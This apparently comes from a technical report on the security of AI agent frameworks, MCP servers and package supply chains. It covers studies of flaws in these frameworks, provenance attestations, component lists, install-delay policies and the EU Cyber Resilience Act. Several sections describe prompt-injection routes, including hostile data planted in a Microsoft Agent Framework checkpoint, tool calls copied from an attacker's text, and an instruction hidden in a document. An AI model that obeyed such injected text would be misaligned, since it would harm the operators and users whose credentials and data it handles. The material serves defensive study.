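Ananto and colleagues sent the inputs directly to the tools, so their results do not show how often a model would pass on a hostile value. They also found that six frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and Agent Framework, would run a tool call that the model had only copied from an attacker's text. A correctly formatted call is therefore no evidence that the model decided to make it.

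The 43% figure also may not apply to MCP servers in general. Many servers that need an account with an outside service dropped out of the sample, and the researchers could run only some of the tools on the rest. Three runs of the test found 436, 428 and 427 candidate bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three, so one clean scan is weak evidence that a server is safe.

### Comparing the responses

| Response | Hijacked release | Hostile maintainer | Tool description changed after approval | Coding flaw in an honest server |
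|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry review | Shortens the exposure | Shortens the exposure | Misses changes on remote servers | Finds some, with many false alarms |
| Publisher verification | Helps if it replaces long-lived tokens | May expose an impostor | No help | No help |
| Pinned tool descriptions | No help | No help if only the code changes | Detects the change | No help |
| Separate processes | Limits the damage if privileges differ | Protects only what the add-on doesn't need | No help | Limits the damage |

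**Registry review** mostly happens after publication. People create 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day, and existing projects can also release new versions. Automated review produces more findings than people can easily check. VirusTotal (2025) set out to scan 17,845 likely MCP server projects with an AI model but paused after a few hundred because the model had flagged so many issues. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, one AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities and a second kept just over 15,000 of them. When an agent using a different model reviewed a random sample of 2,287, it kept 438, or 19%.

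Scanners also disagree. On the 273 servers that Ananto and colleagues tested, Cisco's scanner flagged 46 and the code analysis tool CodeQL flagged 95. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 119, but only 71 of these were among the 118 with confirmed bugs. Together, the six methods flagged 206 servers, so a registry that rejected every flagged server would keep only 67. The methods look for different things, and some flag a tool simply because it is powerful.

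Registries are more useful for removing a hostile release quickly. PyPI can now quarantine a package automatically when enough trusted reporters flag it. It did so when the communications package telnyx was hijacked after the same token leak, but the hostile release was still online for 3 hours 42 minutes. PyPI therefore advises developers to wait about three days before installing new versions. Waiting that long would have avoided both the LiteLLM and the Agent Framework releases. But it also delays security fixes unless the developer exempts them, and it only works if someone else discovers the problem in the meantime.

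**Publisher verification** can make a stolen credential less useful. Under PyPI's Trusted Publishers scheme, a project's build service receives a credential that soon expires, so a thief cannot keep it for later. LiteLLM adopted the scheme after the attack. If it had done so earlier and cancelled its old tokens, the direct upload would probably have failed. However, an attacker who controls the build service could still publish, and verification does not show what a publisher intends. For postmark-mcp, it could at least have shown users that the publisher was not Postmark.

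**Pinning tool descriptions** guards against a server that changes its instructions after someone has approved it. The agent's software saves a hash of each description at approval and asks for approval again if the description changes. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but someone has to read the original description carefully. The hash also does not cover the code, so a server could start copying emails without changing its description. Operators can pin the package version of a server they run themselves, but the owner of a remote server can change its code at any time.

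The Agent Framework malware tried to read secrets from up to 300 other running processes, so moving a guardrail or an MCP server into a **separate process** is not enough if both processes run under the same user account. Each add-on needs its own account or container, with only the credentials and files it uses. These limits also make sense for servers that are not malicious. In tests by Ananto and colleagues, one server deleted files outside its workspace and another closed terminal sessions it had not opened.

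Even strict isolation would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because an add-on that sends email needs a mail credential and a network connection. To block the hidden copy, the operator would need a check that runs after the add-on, such as a mail gateway that rejects any message with a recipient the employee did not approve.

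## How often framework flaws are found and how well they are fixed

Public records of security flaws are a poor guide to which framework has had the fewest, because they depend heavily on where researchers looked and what maintainers chose to publish. They are more useful for learning what mistakes developers make and how often a fix fails.

### Three collections of flaws

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Vulnerabilities in the Large Language Model Supply Chain*, studied 529 flaws in 75 projects. They searched GitHub for popular, active software related to language models, then gathered flaws from public databases, security companies and huntr, a platform that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI software.

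*Security in the Wild*, by Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, uses a much smaller sample of 50 advisories on GitHub. These cover applications built around a language model, such as chat interfaces, and local inference frameworks, which run a model on the user's own hardware. The sample contains no orchestration frameworks, so it is useful mainly for comparison. The paper credits an earlier project, LLMSmith, with the first systematic search in this area, which found 19 remote code execution flaws in 11 frameworks and tools.

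Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 flaws in AI software and kept 205 that involve the model for a dataset called LLMCVE. A flaw qualified if an attack using it entered through the model, passed through the model on the way to another component, or changed the model's behaviour.

| | Wang and colleagues | Gomez-Rangel and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
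|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 529 | 50 | 205 |
| Software | 75 projects | 10 applications, 3 inference frameworks | Drawn from 230 components on huntr's list |
| Period | January 2023 to October 2024 | Each project's start to June 2025 | Mostly 2024 and 2025 |
| Source of the flaws | huntr, public databases, security companies | The projects' security pages on GitHub | Three public databases |
| Common types | Path traversal (130) | Forged server requests in applications (6), crashes or overload in inference frameworks (10) | Code injection (31), unsafe deserialisation (19), path traversal (17) |

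Orchestration frameworks accounted for 33 of the 529 flaws (6.2%) that Wang and colleagues studied, compared with 210 in applications and their user interfaces and 124 in tools for logging and managing models. These shares depend on how many projects of each type the sample contains and how closely people examined them, so they do not show that frameworks are safer. Four projects, none of them an orchestration framework, account for 178 of the flaws. The study period also ended before Microsoft released Agent Framework.

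Poor control of files, connections and other resources caused 45.7% of the 529 flaws. Failure to make untrusted text safe before using it caused another 25.1%, and access control failures caused 12.3%. These shares are approximate because some of the paper's subtotals do not add up to its totals.

The collections are hard to compare because they classify flaws differently. Path traversal, which gives access to files outside a permitted folder, makes up 25% of the flaws Wang and colleagues collected but only 8% of LLMCVE. However, Wang and colleagues combined five codes from the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, while Ma and colleagues' figure covers only the most general code. Wang and colleagues have 43 cases under that code, which is also 8%, so the difference could come entirely from the labels.

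The findings also depend on the researchers' judgement. Two researchers in Wang and colleagues' study labelled a sample separately and scored 0.65 for agreement, where 1 is perfect. After clarifying their rules, they scored 0.91 on another sample. Ma and colleagues sorted 2,888 records in about 240 hours, or about five minutes each, so they may well have misjudged some borderline cases.

Both groups found that few flaws in AI software involve the model. Ma and colleagues kept 7% of their records as AI flaws, and they take the other 93% as evidence that databases often misclassify ordinary flaws as AI flaws. Of the flaws Wang and colleagues studied, 5% came from trusting a model's output too much. Separating AI flaws from ordinary ones makes sense for studying models, but it matters less for judging whether a safety control will hold, since attacks like those on Langflow need no model.

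The totals cannot be added because the collections draw on some of the same databases. For example, both papers discuss CVE-2024-8309, a flaw in which LangChain ran database queries from the model without checking them.

### What Check Point found in six frameworks

More direct evidence about orchestration frameworks comes from Porat and his colleague Shahar Tal at Check Point, who spent about a year examining them. At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026, they presented 11 flaws in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit.

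In Claroty's podcast interview *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, Tal says his team chose to study frameworks because a flaw in one could affect every agent built on it, whatever tools the agent has. He says they had seen very little earlier research on frameworks and found a very significant flaw in nearly every one they examined. Most were kinds of flaws that programmers have known how to prevent for 20 years.

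Callahan (2026) reports in *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* that the worst flaw was in Microsoft Agent Framework. An attacker could use prompt injection to plant hostile data in a checkpoint, and the data could run as code when another user returned to an earlier point in the session. Microsoft paid a $10,000 reward and fixed the flaw before the framework's general release. Tal says the company reworked how the framework saves data, which is more thorough than adding one missing check.

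Google's kit included a development assistant that let outsiders run code without logging in. The kit's deployment command could publish this assistant to the cloud, where it exposed keys and account credentials. Callahan reports that Google first refused to treat this as a bug, then paid a reward and issued a partial fix.

In CrewAI, the weakness was in a PDF-reading library, and Tal traces the vulnerable code back to about 2005. CrewAI's developers wanted only the text of a document, but the library also processed its images and fonts, which Tal doubts they realised. If the emailing agent had used this library, opening a hostile quarterly report could have compromised it, even if the model ignored every instruction in the text.

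Accounts of this research give different totals. The headline of Vaughan (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, refers to 11 CVEs, but Callahan reports that neither the Microsoft flaw nor the Google flaw received a CVE. Tal counts 21 findings and 12 CVEs, but these totals seem to include separate research on Cloudflare.

Another auditor got a different result for CrewAI. In *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks*, northecho-dev reports finding no flaws in it. The two audits may have covered different versions or parts of the code, so both could be right. But a clean audit by one person is weak evidence that a framework is safe.

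### Why a CVE count is not a risk rate

A company that wants to know its risk needs something like the share of agents on a given framework that attackers compromise each year. A CVE count measures something else:

*CVE count = flaws in the code × share that researchers find × share of those that receive a CVE*

Consider two invented frameworks, Alder and Birch:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
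| Flaws in the code | 60 | 100 |
| Share that researchers find | 50% | 10% |
| Share of those that receive a CVE | 100% | 50% |
| **CVEs** | **30** | **5** |
| Agents in use | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Agents that attackers compromise in a year | 200 | 20 |
| **Risk per agent each year** | **0.2%** | **1%** |

Alder has six times as many CVEs as Birch, but the risk to an agent built on Birch is five times as high. Birch also has 90 flaws that no researcher has found and its maintainers therefore can't fix, compared with 30 for Alder. Counting attacks would be misleading too, since Alder has ten times as many compromised agents only because more people use it.

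For real frameworks, the CVE count is often the only one of these figures a customer can look up. Tal puts LangChain's downloads at about 300 million a month, but downloads do not measure how many agents are running.

The number of flaws recorded in a piece of software depends heavily on how much attention researchers give it. After removing duplicates and irrelevant records, Wang and colleagues had 597 candidate flaws, of which 397 came from huntr, a platform where researchers can earn money by finding flaws. Software that huntr covers will therefore tend to have more recorded flaws. Ma and colleagues took their list of components from the same platform, so the two collections share this bias, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

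Academic researchers have concentrated on the part of the agent that takes in text and other input. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 56 (66%) dealt with this "perception layer", and only four (4.7%) dealt with the "action layer", where the agent calls tools and runs code.

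The figure for the action layer may be too low, since the review's table cites nine papers under that heading. But even nine would be only 11%, so the imbalance looks real. Hossain and colleagues attribute it partly to convenience, since researchers can test many attacks on a model's input without building a full agent. They do not think it reflects how risk is distributed.

Disclosure policy can make a careful maintainer look worse than a secretive one. Microsoft and Google each paid Check Point for a serious flaw that never appeared in a CVE count. Tal says Cloudflare confirmed two critical flaws but issued neither CVEs nor advisories, citing a project policy. A company that picked the framework with the fewest CVEs would be rewarding maintainers for leaving flaws out of the count.

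Flaw totals depend on whether researchers count bugs or affected tools. The 253 bugs that Ananto and colleagues confirmed in 118 MCP servers affected 343 tools, according to Divya (2026), in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools*. Counting tools instead of bugs would raise the total by over a third for the same tests.

A customer comparing frameworks would learn more from reading a few past advisories than from counting them. The advisories can show whether the maintainers explain who is affected, how long they took to respond, and whether they fixed the cause of the flaw or only blocked one attack.

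### Fixes that do not hold

Of the 529 flaws Wang and colleagues examined, 300 (56.7%) had a fix. They judged 24 of those fixes (8%) ineffective, and these led to 34 further flaws. The true failure rate is probably higher, because every ineffective fix in their table is linked to at least one later flaw, so a bad fix that nobody had yet bypassed would not be included.

LlamaIndex ran Python code that the model had written, so prompt injection could lead to remote code execution (CVE-2023-39662). The maintainers' fix rejected code that contained certain patterns, but harmful code without those patterns could still run (CVE-2024-3271). Semantic Kernel's list of forbidden names had the same weakness.

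Path traversal accounted for 11 of the 24 failed fixes, and injection for six. Both are easy to fix incompletely. For example, an attacker can write the same file path in several ways, and a check may recognise only some of them. Wang and colleagues recommend converting each path to one standard form and then comparing it with a list of permitted folders.

A fix can also be correct but cover only one of several routes to the same code, as Langflow's second flaw suggests. Most of the bugs that northecho-dev found were missing checks that were present in a parallel part of the same framework. The auditor's most productive method was to read the code and look for places where each check should appear but didn't. Maintainers can do the same before they publish a fix, which takes much less effort than handling another disclosure.

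Gomez-Rangel and colleagues' sample has a much higher fix rate, with 46 of the 50 flaws (92%) fixed. But many maintainers publish an advisory only once a fix is ready, so a sample of advisories will contain few unfixed flaws. Much of Wang and colleagues' sample came from huntr, where a report can become public even if the maintainer never responds. The gap between 92% and 57% is therefore not good evidence that either group of maintainers is more diligent.

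### Fixes written by coding agents

Tal says most of the flaws he and Porat reported were simple to fix, often because the code was missing a check or had a wrong calculation. This suggests that AI agents could write many of the fixes. Ma and colleagues tested how well agents fix flaws that involve a model.

The researchers rebuilt the vulnerable software for 101 of the 205 flaws and wrote a working attack for each. They then asked five coding agents, running on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2-Codex, to repair the software. Two of the agents worked only on Python projects, so they attempted 71 of the flaws. A fix could stop the prepared attack but miss others or break the software, so stopping that attack was not enough to count as success, and five researchers checked the fixes by hand.

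The best combination, the agent OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, correctly fixed 54 of 101 flaws (53%) on its first attempt. The same agent fixed only nine with GPT-4o, so the choice of model matters a lot, and newer models may do considerably better.

Ma and colleagues compare the 53% with OpenHands' score of 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and conclude that flaws involving a model are harder to fix than conventional ones. That comparison is weak because SWE-bench Verified consists of general software bugs, not security flaws. A comparison within their own results is more convincing, since OpenHands fixed 8 of the 28 prompt injection flaws (29%) and 46 of the other 73 (63%).

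Across all the agents, 626 attempts failed. In 119 of them, the agent produced no usable fix, often because it couldn't find the faulty code or ran out of budget. The researchers rejected the fixes from the other 507 attempts. Over 70% of these fixes left some attacks possible or damaged the software's normal functions.

The researchers describe one case of each kind. In a LlamaIndex add-on that let a model write database queries, an attacker could control the queries through prompt injection. The coding agent changed how the software passed the query to the database but did not restrict what the query could do. In Vanna, a library that has a model write code for charts, the agent blocked the attack with rules so strict that ordinary charts stopped working.

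These failures are hard to avoid without knowing what the software is for. Vanna has to run code written by a model, so a good fix must distinguish code that draws useful charts from harmful commands, or run both in a sandbox. A maintainer who accepts fixes from an agent should test them on a range of legitimate tasks and against several versions of the attack.

Someone also has to review and release the fixes. Tal expects most important projects to take one to three years to adopt AI systems that find and repair flaws, because setting them up requires a lot of attention from maintainers. He had seen such a system in almost none of the projects he and Porat examined.

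### From the maintainer to the running agent

Gomez-Rangel and colleagues found that the median time between the release of a vulnerable version and the release of a fixed one was 41 days for applications and 398.5 days for local inference frameworks. These figures measure how long flaws lasted in released software, not how quickly maintainers acted on a report, because a flaw may go unnoticed for most of that time.

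The longest times also depend partly on an assumption. When an advisory did not say which version introduced a flaw, the researchers assumed it had been there since the project's first release. They did this for 14 of the inference framework flaws and 5 of the application flaws.

The LangGraph flaws give some idea of how long it takes to fix a reported flaw in an orchestration framework. Porat reported two of them on 19 November 2025, and the maintainers fixed one in December and the other about three months later.

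A fixed release protects an agent only once the agent is running it. Suppose the emailing agent reads the quarterly report with a PDF library that its framework installed, and someone finds a flaw in the library. The fix then has to pass through several hands:

1. The library's maintainer publishes a fixed version.
2. If the framework accepts only older versions of the library, the framework's maintainer has to change that and publish a new release.
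3. The application developer updates the list of approved packages, tests the agent and builds it again.
4. The operator installs the new build and restarts the agent, because a running program keeps using the old code.
5. If the fix includes a protection that is off by default, like LangGraph's strict mode, someone has to turn it on.

If these steps took a hypothetical 3, 20, 14, 7 and 0 days, the agent would remain vulnerable for 44 days after the library's maintainer began work on the fix, even though nobody in the chain was especially slow. Attackers reached Sysdig's Langflow decoys 20 hours after disclosure, so the operator needs some protection that does not depend on the fix. In this case, the operator could stop the agent from opening PDF files, or open them in a sandbox that lacks the mailbox credential.

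Indirect dependencies are easy to overlook. The developer of the emailing agent chose the framework, not the PDF library, and may not know that the agent uses the library. An advisory for the library might not mention the framework, so the developer has to check every installed package, including indirect dependencies, against new advisories.

Fixed package lists keep out hijacked releases like LiteLLM's, but they keep a vulnerable library in place until someone changes the list. The best compromise is probably to keep the list, check it against new advisories every day, and let security fixes skip any waiting period once someone has quickly reviewed them.

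Customers of a hosted service can avoid most of these steps because the provider updates the software for them. Operators who host the software themselves first have to learn about the fix. The Cloudflare flaws affected software that the company runs on its own servers and also distributes through npm. Tal told Claroty that a fixed version came out in June 2026, but that its release notes did not mention the flaws. A scanner would not have alerted an operator who had pinned the January version, because there was no advisory for the scanner to match.

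## What signatures, build records and component lists can prove

A hash shows that a file matches the one a developer reviewed, but not where the file came from. Developers need a provenance attestation for that, which is a signed statement of which source and build process produced the file. Attestations can expose releases that attackers upload with stolen credentials. They don't show that the code is harmless, and most packages still lack them.

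### How a release gets its signature

Suppose the maintainers of the PDF library inside the emailing agent publish a new version on PyPI using short-lived credentials:

1. In advance, they register with PyPI the workflow that may publish the library. A workflow is a script in the project's repository that a build service, such as GitHub Actions, runs.
2. The build service runs the workflow, which turns the source code into a package file.
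3. The service gives the workflow an identity token, a short-lived credential that identifies the repository and the workflow.
4. The workflow creates a new pair of cryptographic keys and sends the public key, with an identity token, to Fulcio, a certificate authority that the Sigstore project operates. Fulcio returns a certificate that ties the key to the workflow.
5. The workflow uses the private key to sign a statement containing the file's hash, and can then discard the key. Sigstore records the signing in a public log called Rekor.
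6. The workflow presents an identity token to PyPI, receives an upload credential that expires after 15 minutes, and uploads the file with its attestation.
7. PyPI accepts the attestation only if the signer matches the registered publisher and there is proof that the certificate and the signature are in Sigstore's public logs.

The maintainers never store a long-lived signing key, so an attacker has none to steal, but users have to trust Fulcio to check identities properly. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* compares this to how browsers rely on certificate authorities for websites. Outsiders can watch the public logs for certificates that Fulcio should not have issued.

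PyPI accepts two kinds of attestation for each file. A publish attestation identifies the registered publisher. The other kind uses the format of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software from tampering. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, this second kind also gives the repository, the exact version of the source code and details of the workflow.

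SLSA grades builds by how hard this record is to forge:

| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of the build, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, but anyone can easily forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Changes to the file after the build |
| 3 | A service that also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build's own steps | Most tampering during the build |

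The level applies to a single build, not to the packages it depends on. A framework could reach Level 3 and still install a PDF library with no build record.

### What a successful check establishes

The ONNX project, which maintains an open format for AI models, publishes signed attestations for its Python package. It tells users to run a checking program with the address of the project's repository. A successful check shows that the file has not changed since it was signed and that ONNX's own build system built and published it.

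The address matters because anyone can sign a file from their own repository. A check that only confirms that an attestation exists would accept a hostile file that an attacker had signed.

Even if the address is right, a valid signature proves only that the signer had access to the project's identity during the build. The user still has to decide whether to trust the project. In *You shouldn't trust trusted publishing*, William Woodruff, who worked on PyPI's attestations, similarly describes short-lived credentials as a form of authentication that cannot show whether a package is safe.

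### One attack, two kinds of hostile file

In December 2024, an attacker published four hostile versions of Ultralytics, a Python library for computer vision. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) shows that the attacker used two methods. For versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, the attacker tampered with a cache of files that the project's build reused, so the genuine workflow packaged the hostile code. For versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, the attacker uploaded the files directly with an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked.

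Suppose an installer had accepted Ultralytics only with an attestation from the project's own workflow:

| Check | 8.3.41, from the genuine workflow | 8.3.45, with the old token |
|---|---|---|
| Does the file match the signed hash? | Yes | There is no attestation |
| Is the signer the project's registered workflow? | Yes | There is no signer |
| Is the signing in the public log? | Yes | There is no entry |
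| Result | Accepted | Rejected |

The old token let the attacker upload a file but did not give them the workflow's identity, so they could not produce the expected signature. In the first case, the workflow itself signed the malicious file. Every statement in the attestation was true, because the file did come from that workflow.

Glenn Jocher, the founder of Ultralytics, said the attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. Woodruff disagreed, according to Socket, because the workflow had produced valid attestations and PyPI had correctly verified them. The attestations also helped the investigators by showing that the first two versions had come through the workflow, so the hostile code must have been in the source repository or entered during the build.

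SLSA's Level 3 addresses this kind of attack by requiring that one build cannot influence another, as can happen through a shared cache. But attackers have since hijacked other build systems. getcommit.dev's *OIDC Provenance Didn't Save TanStack or Red Hat* reports that in May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm within six minutes, all with valid attestations. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) counts 119 malicious npm versions that attackers published through the projects' own registered publishers. That count probably includes many of the TanStack versions.

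Maintainers should therefore protect the workflow as carefully as a password. PyPI's *Security model* advises them to let only people they would trust with a publishing token start it. npm offers staged publishing, in which a person approves each release with a second login factor before it becomes available. This would stop an attacker who controls only the build system, unless the maintainer unknowingly approved the malicious release.

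### Rebuilding a package to check it

An independent rebuild can catch a malicious file that the genuine build system has signed. Someone else builds the package from the public source code and compares the result with the published file. If an attacker added code during the build, the two files should differ unless the second build uses the same compromised tools or cache.

Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tried this automatically on 34,005 packages from four registries. They counted a rebuild as a match if its files were identical or differed only in parts that don't run, such as documentation. Among packages without attestations, they could complete a comparison for 49.1% on PyPI and 50.9% on npm, and 64.6% and 52.9% of those comparisons matched. The overall success rate was therefore:

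*PyPI: 49.1% × 64.6% ≈ 32%*

*npm: 50.9% × 52.9% ≈ 27%*

Even these rates are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers left out packages without a link to a public repository. But a more thorough rebuilding program would probably match more packages.

A failed match is weak evidence of an attack. In the mismatches the researchers examined, 61% of the causes were ordinary differences, such as files the release workflow had generated or changed. One package did not match because its maintainers built it with version 3.2.3 of a tool and the researchers' system used version 3.2.6.

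Packages with attestations matched more often when rebuilt, but mainly because their maintainers had better build practices. When Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same attested packages with and without the recorded information, using that information raised the success rate by only 3.6 percentage points on PyPI and 1.5 on npm. To make rebuilding practical, maintainers would also have to record the exact versions of their build tools.

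### How many packages have attestations

Measured adoption of attestations depends heavily on whether researchers count packages or uploads. Solarin and colleagues found attestations for the latest release of 2.0% to 6.6% of all packages, depending on the registry. PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of uploads that year had an attestation. The share of uploads is probably higher because active projects upload more often and are more likely to adopt new practices.

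Santos-Grueiro looked only at packages that publish releases regularly. On npm, 51.4% of the popular packages and 25.9% of the randomly chosen ones had signed provenance. On PyPI, 40% to 53% of popular packages and 20% to 32% of random ones had it, depending on the sample. When PyPI introduced attestations in 2024, just over 5% of its top 360 projects used them, according to Sigstore, so adoption among popular packages seems to have grown quickly.

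An attestation only protects users if somebody checks it. One way to make checking easier is to store the expected publisher in the project's lock file, the fixed list of packages and hashes that the installer follows. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains that Python's standard lock file can include this information. If an attacker uploaded a release directly, developers updating the lock file would see that the attestation had disappeared.

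### What a component list adds

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. It is mainly useful after someone has discovered a problem. When LiteLLM's maintainers announced the hijack, a company with an SBOM for every agent could have searched those SBOMs for the two hostile versions, including in agents whose developers had not chosen LiteLLM themselves.

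A build record doesn't replace an SBOM. SLSA's format lists dependencies only on a best-effort basis and need not include their versions or licences. The two work well together because a signed build record can also show how the SBOM was produced.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) has to list what the developer actually installed. An SBOM generated from a list of requirements may omit a package's exact version, or a package that the installer added later. In August 2025, CISA proposed that SBOMs also include each component's hash, the name of the tool that made the SBOM and the stage at which the tool ran.

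The two main SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have additions for AI. SPDX 3.0 has fields for a model's type, training, known limitations and safety risk, and for how far the system acts without human involvement. CycloneDX can list a model with its intended uses and test results. It can also list outside services, such as a remote MCP server, and record whether using one crosses a trust boundary.

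For the emailing agent, a useful list would include:

- the model's name and exact version
- a hash of the system prompt
- each tool's version, and a hash of the description that the model receives
- the guardrail settings, such as whether sending an email requires approval

CycloneDX can describe prompts and settings as configuration data, so developers don't need a new format for them. An auditor could use a list of them to find every agent that sends email without approval, or to see that someone had changed a prompt since the last safety test.

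A component list shows how the developer configured the agent, not whether a guardrail ran or worked. If another company hosts the model, the developer has no model file to hash and has to rely on the name and version that the company provides.

### Which practice helps with which failure

| Practice | Wrong-name package | Stolen credential | Compromised build | Hostile maintainer | Honest coding error |
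|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hashes | Block a substituted file, but not a look-alike that someone approved | Keep the new file out until the next upgrade | Keep the new file out until the next upgrade | Keep the new file out until the next upgrade | No help, as they keep the flawed file in place |
| Attestations | Help only if the developer knows the right repository | Expose the upload, if the project normally has them and someone checks | No help in blocking the file, as the genuine workflow signs it | No help, as the maintainer controls the workflow | No help, as the file is genuine |
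| SBOMs | Show the wrong name, if someone looks for it | Help find affected agents afterwards | Help find affected agents afterwards | Help find affected agents afterwards | Help find agents that need the fix |
| Reproducible builds | No help, as a look-alike can match its own source | Expose code that is missing from the public source | Expose the added code, if the second build is independent | Help only if the public source lacks the hostile code | No help, as the rebuild contains the same error |
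| Delayed adoption | Helps if someone finds a new look-alike in time | Helps if someone finds the release in time | Helps if someone finds the release in time | Helps less if the maintainer hides the code well | Avoids some faulty releases, but delays fixes |

No practice in the table reliably stops a hostile maintainer, so limits on what the package can do are still necessary.

Attestations offer little protection against look-alike package names because an attacker can publish a package under such a name with a valid attestation from their own repository. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) adds that npm's and PyPI's attestations show who built a file but not which registry distributed it. They therefore do not directly prevent dependency confusion.

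Pinning a version without its hash carries a further risk, because a release can contain several files. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen token could have added a hostile file to a release that had been stable for years. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a post by PyPI's Seth Larson quoted in Willison (2026). Larson did not know of anyone who had used this method.

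### Testing the practices on past attacks

Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 incidents, ten on npm and two on PyPI, in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. He tested how many of these releases a delay would have kept out. He also tested a rule from pnpm, an installer for JavaScript packages, which refuses a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release.

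| Practice | Malicious releases kept out, of 41 |
|---|---|
| One-day delay | 36 |
| Seven-day delay | 40 |
| Refusing weaker evidence | 17 |
| One-day delay and refusing weaker evidence | 41 |

The delay did well because the malicious releases stayed online for a median of only 3.1 hours. The one release that the seven-day delay was not credited with stopping has no known removal time. The results cover only attacks that somebody discovered and documented, so they provide little evidence about hostile code that stays hidden for months. The perfect score in the last row is also less certain than it looks, because Santos-Grueiro had to infer that the five releases the one-day delay missed had no provenance.

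The pnpm rule can work only if a package had evidence before the attack. In a wider set of 1,654 attacked npm packages, only 17.5% did. The rule checks whether evidence is present, not whether it comes from the right repository. Santos-Grueiro estimates that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 refused releases past the rule by adding their own evidence.

Requiring a particular repository and workflow would be a stronger check, but it has to ignore details that normally change. When Santos-Grueiro compared the full signing identity between releases, 75.8% of packages with at least two signed releases triggered an alert. Most of these alerts were false alarms, because the identity includes the branch or version label of the source code. Without that part, the share fell to 13.9%.

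### The cost of delaying an urgent fix

If a company had waited seven days to install a Langflow fix released at disclosure, its server would have remained vulnerable for 148 hours after attackers reached Sysdig's decoys.

According to PyPI, the dependency update tools Renovate and GitHub's Dependabot avoid this by skipping the delay for security updates by default. An exemption should depend on a public advisory that names the fixed version. Release notes are not enough, since an attacker with a stolen credential could describe a hostile release as an urgent fix.

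Strict rules about evidence can also block fixes. In July 2023, a maintainer of the npm package semver manually published a security fix for an older version, without provenance. Newer versions already had provenance, so pnpm's rule flags the fix as a possible takeover. When Santos-Grueiro turned on the rule and tried to install 1,000 popular packages, 16 installations failed, 14 of them because of this release.

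Developers can exempt the blocked release, but the exemption should cover only that version. Santos-Grueiro found 290 projects that had exempted whole packages. In March 2026, for example, an attacker hijacked axios, a widely used npm package. The rule blocks both the maintainers' genuine version 0.30.3 and the attacker's 0.30.4, so a developer who exempted all of axios to get 0.30.3 would also have let in 0.30.4.

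Relatively few projects use a delay so far. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects (9%) had adopted Dependabot's delay within ten months of its release. Seven days was the most common setting. One further project had misspelled the setting's name, so its configuration file appeared to contain a delay but Dependabot applied none. Auditors should check that the delay is actually applied to new releases.

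### What the EU now requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Component lists (SBOMs) do not become mandatory under the Act until the later date, as noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* confirms.

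Manufacturers must now report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of one, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For an incident, it is due within a month of the fuller notification.

TechTarget explains that severe incidents include inserting malicious code into a product, so a hijacked release could count. Manufacturers do not have to report flaws they fix before anyone exploits them. The duties cover products already on the market, even after support ends, but Addleshaw Goddard notes that manufacturers do not have to search old products for problems.

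The Act does not cover open-source software that people publish without any commercial activity, so a volunteer who maintains a PDF library has no reporting duty. It puts lighter obligations, including some reporting duties, on "stewards", which are organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source projects intended for commercial use. A company that sells a product containing open-source components is responsible for the whole product. If the developer of the emailing agent sold it to other companies, the developer would also have to deal with flaws in the framework and the PDF library. An agent that a company builds only for its own staff would probably fall outside the Act.

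The required software bill of materials (SBOM) must be machine-readable and cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, but manufacturers do not have to publish it. An SBOM that lists only top-level dependencies could miss an indirect one such as LiteLLM, so developers should list every component they install.

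## Auditing a deployed agent

An auditor has to trace the routes an attack could take, try them on the assembled agent and read the records of real runs. A list of components doesn't show what the agent will do when, for example, someone hides an instruction in a quarterly report.

### Components and permissions

For the emailing agent, the auditor starts with the component list and adds every account, credential and tool the agent can use. The auditor should check permissions in the systems that grant them, because the application's settings may say a credential is for sending email while the mail server also lets it read every inbox. If the operator narrows such permissions first, the auditor has fewer routes to trace.

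The auditor also lists the safety controls. Koch recommends writing each one in a fixed form that states who acts, the type of action, the resource, the condition, the decision, the evidence and the person responsible. An entry for the emailing agent could read: "The emailing agent may email the finance team if the employee has approved the message. The mail gateway refuses anything else and logs its decision, and the head of IT security is responsible." If the auditor can't fill in the evidence or the person responsible, that gap is worth reporting.

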